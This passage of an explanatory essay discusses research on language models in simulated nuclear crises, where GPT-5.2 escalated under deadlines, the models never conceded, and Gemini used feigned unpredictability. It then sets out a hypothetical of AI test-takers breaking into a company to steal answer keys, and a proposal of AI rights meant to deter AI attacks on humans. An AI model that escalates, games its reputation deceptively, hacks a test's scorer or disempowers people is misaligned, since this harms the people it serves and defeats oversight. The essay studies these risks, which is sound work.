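| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents could safely escalate, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with one. Someone who had watched only the open-ended games would have formed a confident but badly wrong view of it. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because there were few games and each deadline belonged to a particular scenario.

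GPT-5.2's opponents made the mistake that observer would have made. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. GPT-5.2 chose drastic steps in both games, although they became all-out nuclear war only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. Game theory could have helped Gemini, because a rational player that has behaved well to protect its reputation has less reason to do so as the end of the game approaches.

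The models could also misread each other by assuming that others thought as they did. Once a crisis became serious, Claude often did more than it had announced. GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, attributed this to "poor self-calibration", while Payne thinks it was deliberate. Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability a tool and, like Nixon, claimed to be calculating behind it. It won only 4 of its 12 games against the other models.

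In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to concede, or that they may have thought any concession would ruin their reputation. They may also have been acting as they expected a leader in such a story to act. Anyone who wanted a concession from one of these models would need to know which explanation was true, because guaranteeing that its reputation would not suffer could work only if it was refusing to concede for that reason.

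### Inferring AI agents' aims from an attack

The same kind of question could arise outside a simulation. Suppose a group of AI agents taking a cybersecurity test break into the computers of a company that stores the answer keys. They may want to steal the keys or to understand how the test's scorer works.

The break-in alone would fit either motive, or agents that were simply following one another. Investigators would have more evidence if the agents had sent each other messages. But people often misreport their own motives, and an agent's messages may not reveal what caused its behaviour either.

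Even if the investigators correctly concluded that the agents wanted to understand the scorer, they would not yet know why. The agents might want to understand it only to get a higher score, or they might see understanding it as part of the task. The difference would matter for preventing another attack, because moving the answer keys would not stop agents from wanting to understand the scorer, and explaining the scorer would not satisfy agents that wanted the highest possible score.

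### Would rights give AI systems a reason to keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a way to live safely with AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. They argue that people and such systems would by default be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting means disempowering or destroying the other side. To change this, they would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Both sides could then gain so much from trade that neither would want to lose it by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think giving AI systems only a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little to prevent attacks.

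Suppose B can gain 50 by attacking, which ends all trade, or 10 a year by trading. If B cares about each year 90 per cent as much as the one before, trading forever is worth 100 to it, so it trades. If it cares only 70 per cent as much, trading forever is worth about 33, so it attacks.

This can work even if B isn't ultra-rational and doesn't share human values, but B must want something it can get by trading, care enough about the future, believe that people will honour their contracts, and act on all this reliably. If B had a 2 per cent chance each year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one attack over 30 years would be about 45 per cent. Raising the gains from trade would reduce this risk if B made fewer mistakes when it had more to lose from them, as quantal response models assume. But if B's mistakes came from odd wording or a long chain of reasoning, better terms might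 make no difference.

If B did not respond to incentives at all, the proposal could make things worse, because B would have money and legal standing but no more reason to keep the peace. People would then have to rely on limiting what B could do. Before signing a contract with B, A could at least offer the same terms in several wordings and see whether B gave the same answer each time.
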